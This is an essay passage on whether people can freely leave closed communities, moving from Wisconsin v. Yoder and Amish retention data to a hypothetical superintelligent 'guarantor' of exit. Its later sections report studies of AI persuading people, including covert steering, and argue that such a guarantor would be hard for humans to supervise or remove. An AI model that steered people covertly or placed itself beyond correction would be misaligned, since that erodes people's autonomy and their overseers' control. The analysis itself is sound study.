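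Even a fair class would take something away from some communities. Alexander's rule on media lets an island of people who reject modern technology keep out televisions, but every child there would learn in the class that televisions exist. Parents could still pass on their way of life, but they couldn't raise children who had never imagined another. If a community's way of life depends on nobody knowing about modern medicine, an honest lesson might end it within a generation. The adults would lose something important to them, but to prevent that loss they would have to keep their children from ever finding out what they were missing, which is much more to ask than to live without medicine themselves.

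### Wisconsin v. Yoder

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972) is the best-known ruling on how much schooling a religious community may refuse. It concerned the Amish, a Christian group whose members live mostly in the rural United States, do without cars and televisions, and join the church by baptism as young adults. Three fathers in Wisconsin stopped sending their children to school after the eighth grade. The children were 14 and 15, and state law required them to attend until they were 16. A county court fined each father five dollars.

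Before the trial, the fathers' lawyer suggested a compromise that Pennsylvania already used. Amish teenagers there spent three hours a week with an Amish teacher, worked at home the rest of the time, and kept a journal of what they did. Wisconsin's school superintendent rejected it because it wasn't "substantially equivalent" to ordinary schooling.

The Supreme Court sided with the fathers, holding that the Constitution's protection of religious freedom prevented the state from forcing Amish parents to send their children to high school. Chief Justice Warren Burger accepted expert testimony that high school could destroy the Amish community by exposing teenagers to worldly values just as they were preparing for baptism. He thought one or two more years of school would add little, since the Amish trained their children well for farm life and had supported themselves for centuries.

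Wisconsin objected that children who later left the Amish would be badly prepared for life outside. Burger called this "highly speculative", because the state had no specific evidence that people were leaving or that those who left became a burden on society. He also feared that if the state "saved" a child by requiring two more years of school, it would largely determine her religious future.

But the other opinions cited evidence that people were leaving the Amish. Justice Byron White, who agreed with the result, pointed to testimony that many children left when they came of age, and noted that some might want to become nuclear physicists or ballet dancers. He would have seen the case very differently if the parents had refused all schooling. Justice William O. Douglas cited a Pennsylvania church that had lost 30% of its young people, and reports of losses of up to 50% elsewhere.

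The ruling would help few of Alexander's islands. Burger relied heavily on the long record of the Amish and thought few other groups could make such a strong case. A community founded last year on a new theory of child-rearing would have no such record.

Douglas dissented in part because the Court had weighed the parents' interests against the state's and left out the children's. Yoder's daughter Frieda, who was 15, was the only child who had testified, and she said that her religion was the only reason she had stopped going to school. Douglas therefore agreed with the Court about her father, but he wanted the Wisconsin courts to ask Barbara Miller and Vernon Yutzy what they wanted before excusing their fathers. The majority replied that the children weren't parties to the case and that nobody had shown any conflict between them and their parents. It left open what should happen if an Amish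 child asked to attend high school.

Douglas was right that the decision affected the children's future more than their parents'. But Frieda's testimony shows how little a public hearing can reveal. The state was prosecuting her father, and saying that she wanted to go to school would have helped the prosecution. A private conversation away from home would have been better evidence.

### When a child's request should count

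Alexander lets the daughter leave the moment she decides to and mentions no minimum age. Taken literally, this would let a six-year-old leave because she was angry about her bedtime. Douglas cited psychologists who thought that a 14-year-old's moral and intellectual maturity approached an adult's, and noted that courts hear much younger children in custody disputes. But those courts don't have to do what the child asks.

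The right age probably depends on what the child is asking for and how easily she could change her mind. A child of any age who says that someone is hurting her should have a safe place to sleep that night. A 14-year-old who wants to go to high school could attend one outside the community and still live at home, an example of the partial exit that Zucker recommends. Moving away for good could wait until 16 and begin with a trial of a few months, during which her parents keep her room.

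These ages are somewhat arbitrary, but a child should be able to leave before her community can bind her. If girls in a community marry at 16, a right of exit that begins at 18 comes two years late. A guarantor could let each community choose its own age, above some minimum, for marriage, baptism or handing over property, and require that the right to leave begin at least a year earlier.

### The right to an open future

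The philosopher Joel Feinberg gave the classic argument against letting parents close off a child's options. *Feinberg, Mills, and the child's right to an open future* traces the idea to a paper he published in 1980, and notes that people now often use it in debates about genetic selection. Feinberg argued that some rights, such as choosing a religion or a career, can be exercised only by adults but violated during childhood. For example, a baby can't walk down the street, but anyone who cut off her legs would already have violated her right to do so later. He concluded that adults hold such rights in trust for the child, and must not make these choices for her before she grows up.

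Bandman (2001), in *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future*, calls *Yoder* a test case for this right. A girl who leaves school at 14 can easily become an Amish farmer's wife but would find it very hard to become a doctor.

No childhood keeps every option open, though. The demographer Cory Anderson told Penn State that only 154 outsiders had joined the Amish over the past 70 or 80 years. A child who grows up in Chicago therefore has almost no chance of an Amish life, even though the Amish don't turn people away. She has far more careers to choose from than an Amish child does, but if we count deeply different ways of life instead, it's less obvious which child has lost more.

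The political theorist William Galston gives more weight to diversity. In *Expressive Liberty, Moral Pluralism, Political Pluralism* (1999), he argues that a liberal state must leave people and groups room to live by their own understanding of what gives life meaning. Many religious parents think this includes raising their children in the faith. Galston doesn't want schools to train every child to question her upbringing, since he thinks a free society has room for people who never examine their way of life.

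Galston wants schools to teach a civic minimum, which includes tolerance, the basic duties of a citizen and the skills to earn a living. In *Liberal Pluralism*, he also requires that people have an effective right of exit. They must know of alternatives, be able to assess them, be free from brainwashing, and be equipped to take part in some other way of life.

These conditions are more demanding than they sound, because a girl can hardly assess other ways of life without some practice in questioning her own. Galston's minimum therefore reimposes part of what he wanted to spare religious parents. The remaining difference is that Feinberg wants children to have as many options as possible, while Galston requires only a real alternative. Galston's standard is much easier for an inspector to apply. The Washington Examiner's *New research shows diversity among US Amish groups* reports that Amish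 pupils in Indiana and Iowa scored above the state average on standardized tests. Schools like theirs could probably satisfy Galston on basic skills, but they would fall short of Feinberg's ideal because they stop at the eighth grade.

Some philosophers think both standards give parents too little credit. Ebels-Duggan, in *Featured Philosop-her*, points out that even the Amish want their children to follow Amish values of their own accord. In *Moral Education in the Liberal State*, she argues that state-funded schools shouldn't all use a single approach, and that citizens should have latitude to choose the worldview in which their children are educated. A school that presents every religion as one option among many also teaches a worldview. Parents also know their child far better than a visiting teacher does, and a child who grows up without firm beliefs may find it harder to judge other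 people's.

These are good reasons to let parents teach their religion as the truth, but they don't justify hiding from children how to leave the community. A one-hour weekly class would use about 1% of a child's waking time, and parents and the schools they choose could have nearly all the rest.

### Why most Amish children stay

Most Amish children stay in the community. Steve Nolt, who directs a research centre on the Amish, told WYSU (2024) that nearly 90% join the church as adults, and Elizabethtown College's *Population Growth* gives a typical figure of 85% or more. One might expect more of them to leave as soon as they could if strict upbringings mostly made people long to escape.

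These figures alone don't show that the people who stay are happy. Suppose that in one community all 100 young people could leave, and 85 prefer to stay. In another, 60 of the 100 want to leave but only 15 of them can. Both communities keep 85% of their young people, but 45 of those who stay in the second want to leave.

Changes over time help a little to tell these cases apart. In *Key Decisions in the Lives of the Old Order Amish*, Greksa and Korbin (2002) studied an Ohio settlement where many men had given up farming for jobs that brought them into contact with outsiders. About 30% of the people born there between 1928 and 1937 left the Amish, but only 5% of those born between 1958 and 1967 did. If ignorance of the outside world had been the main reason people stayed, more contact should have led more of them to leave. Greksa and Korbin suggest that young people who knew both worlds could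 compare them better, and that most preferred the Amish one.

*Yoder* can't explain the whole decline, because only about 17% of those born between 1938 and 1947 left, and most of them would have decided before 1972.

The strictest Amish groups keep the most children. *The Retention of Young People by the Quakers and the Amish* reports that in Ohio in 2005, the very conservative Andy Weaver Amish kept 97% of their children, the Old Order 86% and the more liberal New Order 60%. These figures are hard to interpret, because strict groups may give their members a stronger sense of belonging but may also make leaving more frightening. According to MAP Ministry's *New research shows diversity among US Amish groups*, the sociologist Donald Kraybill said that conservative groups tend to live in more secluded places, and that their restrictions can make the outside world seem distant and intimidating.

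Having a brother or sister outside the community seems to make young people much more likely to leave. Greksa and Korbin found that at least one younger child left in 15% of families where the eldest stayed Amish and in 60% of families where the eldest left. This could mean that many young people would leave if they had somebody to show them how. But siblings also share parents, and a few unhappy families accounted for many of the departures.

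Limited schooling doesn't seem to have trapped everyone either. Wang (2015) found that more people left the Amish immediately after *Yoder*, and argues that the ban on high school drove out less committed members. This is better evidence about the people who could still leave than about children who grew up later with eight years of school.

The evidence suggests that many Amish people stay because they like the life, but it can't show how many would leave if leaving were easier.

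### One child under three rules

For children, the choice of holder matters most when it comes to money. Suppose the shopkeeper's daughter, Leah, wants to become a geologist, but the district's school stops at 14, and she leaves for good at 18. Suppose also that the guarantor has kept a reserve to give every newborn a full unit. (Without the reserve, parents with two units and six children could give each child at most a third of a unit.) The unit goes either to the district or to Leah, and if it goes to Leah, somebody has to manage it until she grows up.

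| Leah's age | The district holds everything | Her parents manage her unit | An outside trustee manages her unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth | The district gets another unit, and Leah owns nothing | Leah owns a unit, and her parents decide how to use it | Leah owns a unit, and the trustee rents it to the district |
| 14 | She can study outside only if the district or somebody else pays | She can study outside if her parents agree to pay | The trustee can use the rent to pay for school |
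| 18 | She leaves with a ticket and any exit payment the charter promises | She leaves with whatever her parents have kept for her | She leaves with a full unit |

Under the first rule, even a guaranteed exit payment might not help Leah. If the district owes the payment only to members and counts only baptised adults as members, she gets nothing if she leaves before baptism. Among the Amish, leaving before baptism is much easier socially, because the church shuns only those who leave after joining. Exit payments should therefore cover everyone who grew up in a community, including people who never formally joined.

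If Leah's parents manage her unit, they may lose it without meaning to harm her. They might put it into a new prayer hall that she will use if she stays. At 18 she would own part of a building that nobody outside the community wants to buy. Peter Vallentyne suggests a stricter standard for parents in *The Rights and Duties of Childrearing* (2003), where a person's right to raise a child depends on whether holding that right serves the child's best interest. The same test would suit anyone who manages a child's share, and it would rule out the prayer hall.

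An outside trustee could pass the test while letting the district benefit. If the district pays 3% a year to use Leah's unit, the rent comes to 0.54 units over 18 years. The trustee could spend most of it on her food, care and schooling in the district. Since Leah's own money would have paid for much of her childhood, the district would have little reason to charge her an exit tax.

This arrangement would limit what the district could spend. Half the Amish population is under about 20, according to Penn State's interview with Anderson. In a community of 1,000 people with the same age profile, children's trusts would hold nearly half of the 1,000 units. The adults could rent these units for farming, but they couldn't spend them on a sea wall.

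Parents might also object that a trust bribes children to leave, but it wouldn't as long as Leah gets the same unit if she stays. Choy argues that Amish parents already use inheritance to encourage children to stay, by committing themselves to disinherit those who leave. With a trust, parents could still leave their own property to whomever they liked, but they couldn't threaten Leah with having nothing.

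Nobody knows how many more young people would leave if they had a unit of their own. Ericksen, Ericksen and Hostetler (1980), in *The Cultivation of the Soil as a Moral Directive*, argued that Amish culture in one Pennsylvania county survived largely because families could set their children up on farms. They found that the children of men who didn't farm were 5.7 times more likely to leave than farmers' children. In the Ohio settlement, though, the children of factory and construction workers were no more likely to leave. A portable unit might therefore lead many young people to leave communities like the Pennsylvania one, but few to leave communities like the Ohio one.

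Leah should also be protected when the trust ends. If the district asks every adult to hand over a whole unit at baptism, she might sign hers away on her eighteenth birthday, with her family watching. A guarantor could let her lend it to the district from 18 but not give it away until 25. Devout young people would resent the delay, but they could live as full members in the meantime.

### People who may never be able to ask

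Some adults can't use a right of exit even if they have a unit in trust. A man with a severe intellectual disability may never understand what another community is. He needs someone from outside the community who visits regularly, notices whether he seems frightened or neglected, and can ask a court to move him. His relatives should have a say, but not the only say, because they may depend on the community themselves.

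New minds raise a different problem. A copy of an adult would know about other communities from the start and could ask to leave at once, but it might own only the minimum living space that its creator had to provide, so it would need money more than a class.

Dementia is harder, because the person may once have made a real choice. Suppose a woman joined the religious district at 30 and loved it for fifty years. At 80 she asks every evening to go home, meaning a house her parents sold long ago. Putting her on a plane would be cruel. But she might use the same words if she were afraid of her carers, so somebody has to visit often enough to tell the difference.

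## What a superintelligent guarantor of exit could and could not secure

Most of the protections discussed so far, from exit payments to the visitor who notices that an old woman fears her carers, depend on someone outside the community with the power to act. Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that one superintelligence would probably need that power over every community, because otherwise nobody could do anything about the worst communities.

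### One enforcer under many communities

Yudkowsky's argument starts from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most people are minds running on computers. They live in "polises", each perhaps a few metres across and home to trillions of people, and the polises are at peace. Yudkowsky asks why they would be. If weapons are stronger than defences, a single aggressor can start a war. If defences are stronger, a ruling class could create trillions of victims and torture them, and nobody outside could break in to stop it, which he thinks would be even worse than war.

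He compares a future in which each new superintelligence founds its own domain to turning over cards from a deck. Most of the cards are good. Some are evil but keep to themselves, and eventually one turns up that is both evil and aggressive, and it takes over everyone who doesn't already have impregnable defenses. Even if each new domain has only a 1% chance of being abusive, the chance that at least one of the first 100 is abusive is about 63%, and for the first 500 it is over 99%.

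Yudkowsky therefore expected a single operating system, which he called the Sysop, to underlie the whole Solar System. Very different communities could still exist as "skins" on top of it, each with its own rules, but the Sysop would intervene if someone built a skin that let him create and abuse another mind. It would also monitor the people who stayed on Old Earth, since one of them might use a home computer to create a mind and torment it.

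Most residents might never notice the guarantor. Yudkowsky imagines a man who does whatever he likes with the matter he owns until he tries to turn it into a laser aimed at someone's house, and then gets an "illegal operation" error. His point is that an all-powerful system needn't be meddlesome, though he admits that the scenario sounds like a child's fantasy.

Yudkowsky doesn't mention a right of exit here, though a ban on holding people by force would fit easily among the forbidden acts. The other parts of a usable right fit less well. An operating system can stop someone from locking a gate, but when a girl grows up unable to read because nobody taught her, there is no single act to block.

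### What the guarantor could add

A superintelligent guarantor could secure freedom from force more completely than any other condition of exit. UniGov offers a flight the next day, but a guarantor with machines everywhere could send a vehicle within minutes, leaving relatives little time to stop the person from going. It could also prevent a community from carrying out most threats, for example by guarding the person's sister if the elders have threatened to punish her. It would be less effective against a threat to reveal a secret, which takes only a few words to carry out.

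Money and a destination are nearly as easy to secure. The guarantor could advance exit payments, open new land as long as the reserve lasts, and make the capital a good place to live.

A superintelligence could do much more than an ordinary state to help people who leave gain the skills they need. A woman who left school at 12 could take an interpreter and a tutor with her, and learn to read after leaving her community rather than before. But she would not dare to go unless she knew about the tutor and trusted it.

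Knowledge is therefore the hardest condition, because the guarantor has to reach people who haven't asked for anything. In the earlier example, each of five conditions held for 80% of members, and only about 33% met all five. If the guarantor perfected freedom from force, means and destination but left knowledge and skills as they were, the figure would rise to 64%. The other 36% would be free to leave with a full unit, but either wouldn't know it or couldn't cope outside.

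However powerful the guarantor is, it could not make up for everything a person loses by leaving. If a young man leaves his village and his mother wants to stay, the guarantor could move him and give him a way to call her, but she might not answer. It could order another congregation to admit him, but this would take away that congregation's right to choose its members, and it would not make them glad to have him, which is what he wanted. It could rebuild his childhood home exactly, but his family would not be living there.

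Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, gives a formal definition that fits such losses. A right is non-fungible if no compensation in goods could make its holder indifferent between keeping it and losing it. Perrier argues that where such rights are at stake, a government may be unable to reach a fair outcome by redistributing wealth and leaving the rest to markets, as economists often assume it can. Perrier is writing about economies full of very capable AI agents, but the idea also applies to a village. If belonging there is non-fungible for the young man, no exit payment will make up for losing it.

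The guarantor can do even less for a member who wants to stay and change a rule. It could make her threat to leave more credible, which helps if her neighbours would miss her. If they wouldn't, it can give her what she wants only by overruling the community, which is different from guaranteeing exit.

### A thin guarantee and a thick one

A designer could accept these limits and have the guarantor act only when a member asks. The guarantor would then stop the use of force, carry people out, pay them and find them somewhere to live. This thin guarantee requires very little of communities, but it doesn't answer Okin's objection, because it does nothing for people who can't ask or don't want to leave.

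Under a thick guarantee, the guarantor would look for members whose wish to stay is not free. To find them, it would need private access to every member, including those who have shown no interest in leaving, and a theory of when a wish to stay is free. Both requirements would reduce the autonomy that the scheme is meant to protect.

Some communities would find even private access a serious intrusion. An enclosed convent would have to admit a stranger, and a community that had given up computers would have to let a computer question its members, or at least admit a person working for one.

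The theory is a bigger problem. Suppose all 1,000 members of a community say that they want to stay, but 50 of them say so only out of fear or years of conditioning. A test that correctly classifies 95% of each group would flag about 48 of the 50, but also about 48 of the 950 who mean what they say. About half of the people flagged would therefore be contented members who would then have to prove it.

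A superintelligence could presumably make fewer errors in judging whether a member's wish to stay is free, but somebody would still have to define "free". The wish might count as free if she would keep it after learning the facts, which is a reasonable standard, although somebody has to choose the facts. It might count as free only if she would have formed it whatever her upbringing, but then hardly anyone is free, including people who grew up in the capital and want to stay there. Or it might count as free if she would endorse it after long reflection with a much better mind. This standard would apply Yudkowsky's 2004 idea of extrapolation to one person at a time. It doesn't merge different people's values, but it lets the guarantor set aside what the member says in favour of what it predicts a wiser version of her would say.

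Perrier draws a more workable line between benign changes in a person's preferences and manipulation. A change is benign if it comes from the person's own learning or from public information. It is a "manipulation externality" if another party causes it strategically and nobody has priced it, compensated for it or brought it under a rule about rights. Perrier points out that such manipulation is unusual because it alters the preferences by which we would judge whether the person is better off.

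This line is too broad when applied to strict communities, however, because every parent who teaches a child to love the family's religion is deliberately shaping the child's preferences. Perrier exempts influence governed by admissible rights, so a designer would first have to answer the original question of how much influence parents have a right to.

### Interviews, conditions and a narrow mandate

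A designer could also keep the access without the theory. In the annual private hour proposed earlier, the interviewer would tell each adult what a leaver receives and where they could go, ask whether they want anything, and take the answer at face value. A superintelligence could easily talk to 10,000 people for an hour each every year. This would help a woman who has never heard that she owns a unit, but it would do little for one who knows about it and is sure that God forbids her to take it.

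The guarantor would also have difficulty keeping complaints secret. If a wife tells the interviewer that her husband beats her and an inspector visits the next day, the husband will know she reported him. The guarantor could wait a month and then visit twenty households at once, but she would have to live with him until then. It could offer to take her away immediately, but that only works if she is willing to leave.

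A community that accepted interviews as a condition of receiving a share may still have a right to complain about them. One argument against this is that the guarantor hands out resources the community didn't produce, so it may attach conditions, as a government does when it funds a religious school, and a community that can't bear them may decline. But if the guarantor controls all 10,000 units, a community that declines has nothing to live on, and its consent means about as much as that of the young man whose church demands his whole unit. The argument also fails for peoples who held their land before there was a guarantor.

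It would be fairer to give every community enough to live on, with the ban on force as the only condition, and to require interviews only for resources beyond that. But the communities most willing to give up resources to avoid interviews might be the ones where interviews are most needed.

*Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates* proposes that the central body intervene only on exit, partly to preserve trust. If activists used nuclear inspections to promote feminism or gay rights in Iran, the post argues, the inspectors would lose their credibility and Iran would get the bomb. Communities might likewise admit an interviewer who cares only about whether people can leave.

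But a guarantor charged only with protecting exit could still end up regulating schooling, the age of marriage, ownership of the family home and the choice of newspapers, because all of these affect whether people can leave. Narrow mandates can also expand. According to the post, the US federal government began with a short list of powers and used the Great Depression to acquire many more.

It would be safer to limit the guarantor's actions than its purposes. For example, the rules might let it stop the use of force, transport, pay and house people, and speak to them once a year, and forbid everything else, however much good the guarantor expected to achieve.

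### Informing people without steering them

Interviews make sense only if an AI can tell people about leaving without talking them into it. Several experiments published in 2026 are relevant, but none concerned leaving a community, so applying them here requires some extrapolation.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In three of their four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, talked to a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The debaters who served as persuaders had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues and had three weeks to prepare, and the best of them could win £1,000.

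| Persuader | Average shift, compared with a chat about something else |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| The best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 points |
| AI limited to human length and speed | About the same as the coached debaters |
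| AI without limits | About 13 points |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can produce. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but only 12 when the researchers slowed it down. People were bad at noticing false claims, and whether they felt that the persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to the proportion of claims that were inaccurate.

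An exit interviewer that answers every question fully and immediately would therefore be doing what seems to persuade people most, even if it wasn't trying to persuade anyone.

Instructing the guarantor to be neutral may not make it much less persuasive. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,193 Americans, most of whom talked with an AI about a conspiracy theory they believed. An AI instructed to inform people instead of persuading them reduced their belief about as much as one instructed to persuade. Only an AI that had to argue without facts or reasoning reduced it much less.

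*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Nobody has manipulated a woman who leaves because she has learned that she owns a unit and that 40 people from her district live in the next town. But the distinction is less reassuring here because whether to leave home isn't a question of fact in the way that a conspiracy theory usually is. An adviser can steer people using only true statements, for example by describing the capital's university and leaving out how many leavers are lonely.

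A rule against false statements would still be worth having. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI systems argued for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The AI could move people in either direction. Telling it to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting the conspiracies, and later corrections reversed the false beliefs it had encouraged. So a community should perhaps have a chance to reply after each interview, when the member could hear from an elder and from somebody who left and came back.

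Covert steering over a long time seems less dangerous, at least with current systems. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For some of them, the chatbot secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up, which moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. Others used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 21 points.

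Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force people into a persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, agrees that AI is superhuman at persuasion in studies but finds no evidence of it working outside them. A guarantor with compulsory interviews could force people into such a conversation. It would put every member in front of an AI for an hour, about four times as long as a typical conversation in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Private interviews would therefore recreate the conditions in which AI has persuaded people best, even though they seem to be the mildest form of a thick guarantee.

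If an interviewer that argued openly for leaving were as effective as the one in the economic policy experiment, a single round would make 210 more members of a 1,000-person community want to leave. The real number would surely be much lower, because people care more about their homes than about economic policy, but even a tenth of that effect would mean 21 more people wanting to leave.

People may also be less on their guard with an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. Some believed they were talking to an AI and others to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies. Those who thought it was an AI saw less point in trying to change its mind, so they argued back less and it persuaded them more. However, another experiment found that persuasion was similar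 either way.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), which cites that experiment, tests disclosure as a possible safeguard. A chatbot argued for a policy in conversations with 1,500 British adults. It shifted opinion by 12.6 points among people who saw no notice and by 13.1 among those who saw a prominent label saying that AI had generated the content. Among those who also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would defend and the order to conceal its aim, the shift was 6.3 points.

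Members could likewise read the interviewer's instructions before the interview. That might halve how much it steers them, although Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that such notices may work less well once people get used to them, and that whoever runs the chatbot could misreport its purpose. In *Just the Facts*, telling people in advance that the AI would try to change their minds made little difference. A printed page listing the payment, the ticket and a few addresses would probably steer people less than any conversation, but a frightened woman would have no way to ask questions.

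The guarantor could also check afterwards whether the interviews had steered people. Hackenburg and colleagues asked people for their opinions again five to ten months after the conversations, and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If the same is true of decisions to leave, people whom an interviewer talked into leaving should often regret it within a year, and more often than people it only informed. So the guarantor could require communities to keep a leaver's place open for a year, and publish how many return. If only 5 of 60 leavers return, the interviews were probably informing people, but if 40 return, the interviews need changing. The check is imperfect, because some people will return out of loneliness, and some who were talked into leaving will come to like their new lives.

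### Members who never want to leave

Interviews and payments can only help people who might want to leave, and Ramsahoye describes communities that could make sure nobody does. The essay sorts possible futures by cultural integrity (how well a culture reproduces itself in newcomers and children) and membrane permeability (how easily people and ideas cross its borders). If integrity is high and permeability is low, every community becomes a closed system. AI could screen all incoming information. In the extreme case, a community could manufacture members whose values fit it from the start, so that they never want to leave.

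If the borders were forced open, one expansionist culture or very infectious set of ideas might spread everywhere and leave only a single culture. Defences against such a takeover can also trap a community's members, and freeing the members makes a takeover easier. Aaron Aggarwal, who wrote a subsection of the essay, calls this the symmetry problem. He argues that there may be a workable middle only if communities can make their defences selective, and nobody knows yet whether they can.

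One possible rule, which the essay does not propose, would let a community block anything its members had not asked for, such as broadcasts and missionaries, but not the guarantor's answers to members' questions. The religious district could keep out advertising for Saturday sales, while a curious teenager there could still learn from the guarantor about life outside it. The rule would not help someone whose upbringing had left her with no questions to ask.

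The guarantor could itself become the infectious influence. If the same AI interviews everyone in all ten communities every year, even a slight bias reaches all of them, and they may slowly grow alike. Hackenburg and colleagues say the effect of repeated conversations still needs research.

Designed members are a more difficult case, because a community of them would pass every inspection. They wouldn't be lying or afraid, yet none of them would leave even if they knew all about the alternatives, each owned a full unit and had a standing invitation from the capital.

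Ordinary upbringing has never been that effective. Even the strictest Amish group in the Ohio figures lost 3% of its children. At that rate, there is about a 5% chance that none of 100 young people leaves. At a loss of 10%, which is closer to the Amish average, the chance is about one in 38,000. If a community raised several hundred young people and never lost one, the guarantor would have good reason to ask how it was making them, though a community could evade this check by designing a few members to leave.

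It's less clear what the guarantor should do next. Yudkowsky's operating system steps in when someone creates a mind and abuses it, but a cheerful villager isn't obviously a victim of abuse. If designing her was wrong, the wrong happened before she existed, so a right to leave comes too late to prevent it. A rule would have to cover how minds are made. It might let a community create people likely to enjoy its way of life, but not people unable to stop wanting it.

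Ramsahoye would allow targeted, non-violent intervention to dismantle a regime that uses the principle of non-interference to lock its members in. That makes sense if some members want to leave, but it's hard to say whom the intervention would free in a village whose members were designed to want to stay.

### No exit from the guarantor

No matter how good the guarantor is at getting people out of communities, it can't get them away from itself, because every destination it offers is within its reach. Someone who distrusts her elders can go to the capital, but she would have nowhere to go if she distrusted the guarantor.

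In 2001 Yudkowsky thought this fear came from experience with human rulers, because evolution gave people a tendency to abuse power that an AI needn't share. He said that his conclusion depended on this. He also treated the enforcer as a means that people should drop if the facts were against it. For example, if no single entity could be trusted with so much power, that would be a reason for having many independent civilisations instead.

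He has since become much more worried about AI. *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates* mentions his recent call for a global law restricting AI research. His argument that an enforcer would be useful can still hold, but it was never evidence that anybody could build a trustworthy one.

A superintelligent guarantor would by definition be hard to supervise. Perrier calls an economy superintelligent when at least one AI in it has abilities that substantially exceed what the surrounding institutions can check and respond to. A council of residents overseeing such a guarantor couldn't easily tell whether it was keeping its promises or only seemed to be.

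Letting people live beyond the guarantor's reach, perhaps around another star, would be the obvious remedy, but an unsupervised exit seems to bring the original problem back. Neither Yudkowsky nor Ramsahoye draws this consequence, although Ramsahoye expects that distance could one day isolate settlements anyway, since nothing travels faster than light. If the guarantor lets people who fear it leave for ever, it must also let torturers leave, or else inspect the passengers and keep watch on them afterwards. Sending a copy of itself on every ship would keep the passengers under its supervision, but without one, some of them will sooner or later found the closed domains that Yudkowsky wanted it to prevent.

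Splitting the work among several systems would reduce the danger a little. One could transport people, another could hold their units and a third could conduct the interviews, and residents could vote to replace any of them. But the system that stops people from using force has to be stronger than everyone it might need to stop, including the voters, so they could not remove it by force. Residents would have only voice against that system, and it could ignore them.

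### Leah, Ruth and Miriam

Leah, the shopkeeper's daughter, is now 18 and wants to leave the religious district to study geology. A thin guarantee is enough for the guarantor to serve her almost perfectly. It could take her to the capital, make sure she has her full unit and find her a room. It could do nothing if her grandmother refused to speak to her again.

Her aunt Ruth is devout and loves the district, but she wants to change the rule that only a husband may start a divorce. A ticket is no use to her, though the private interviews might help if the guarantor published anonymous totals. Suppose the totals showed that 140 women in the district objected to the same rule. Each might have thought she was nearly alone, and Ruth could now start a campaign without anybody having to leave first. The elders might fairly complain that the guarantor had helped to start it. If the campaign fails,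 Ruth needs an independent hearing rather than a better way out.

Miriam is 30, and her parents raised her never to want to leave. Every year since she grew up, she has heard the interviewer's list and said that she is happy where she is. She knows about her unit. Under a thin guarantee, the guarantor takes her word for it. Under a thick one, the guarantor might conclude that she would want something else if she had grown up elsewhere. That is probably true, but it is also true of nearly everyone in the capital.

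The guarantor might be able to persuade her to leave the district. But an AI persuasive enough to overcome thirty years of upbringing could probably make her want almost anything, and nobody could easily tell whether the new wish was more her own than the old one. The guarantor would do better to make sure that no one is threatening her, answer whatever she asks, and keep the unit in her name so that she can still use it to leave if she changes her mind at 50.
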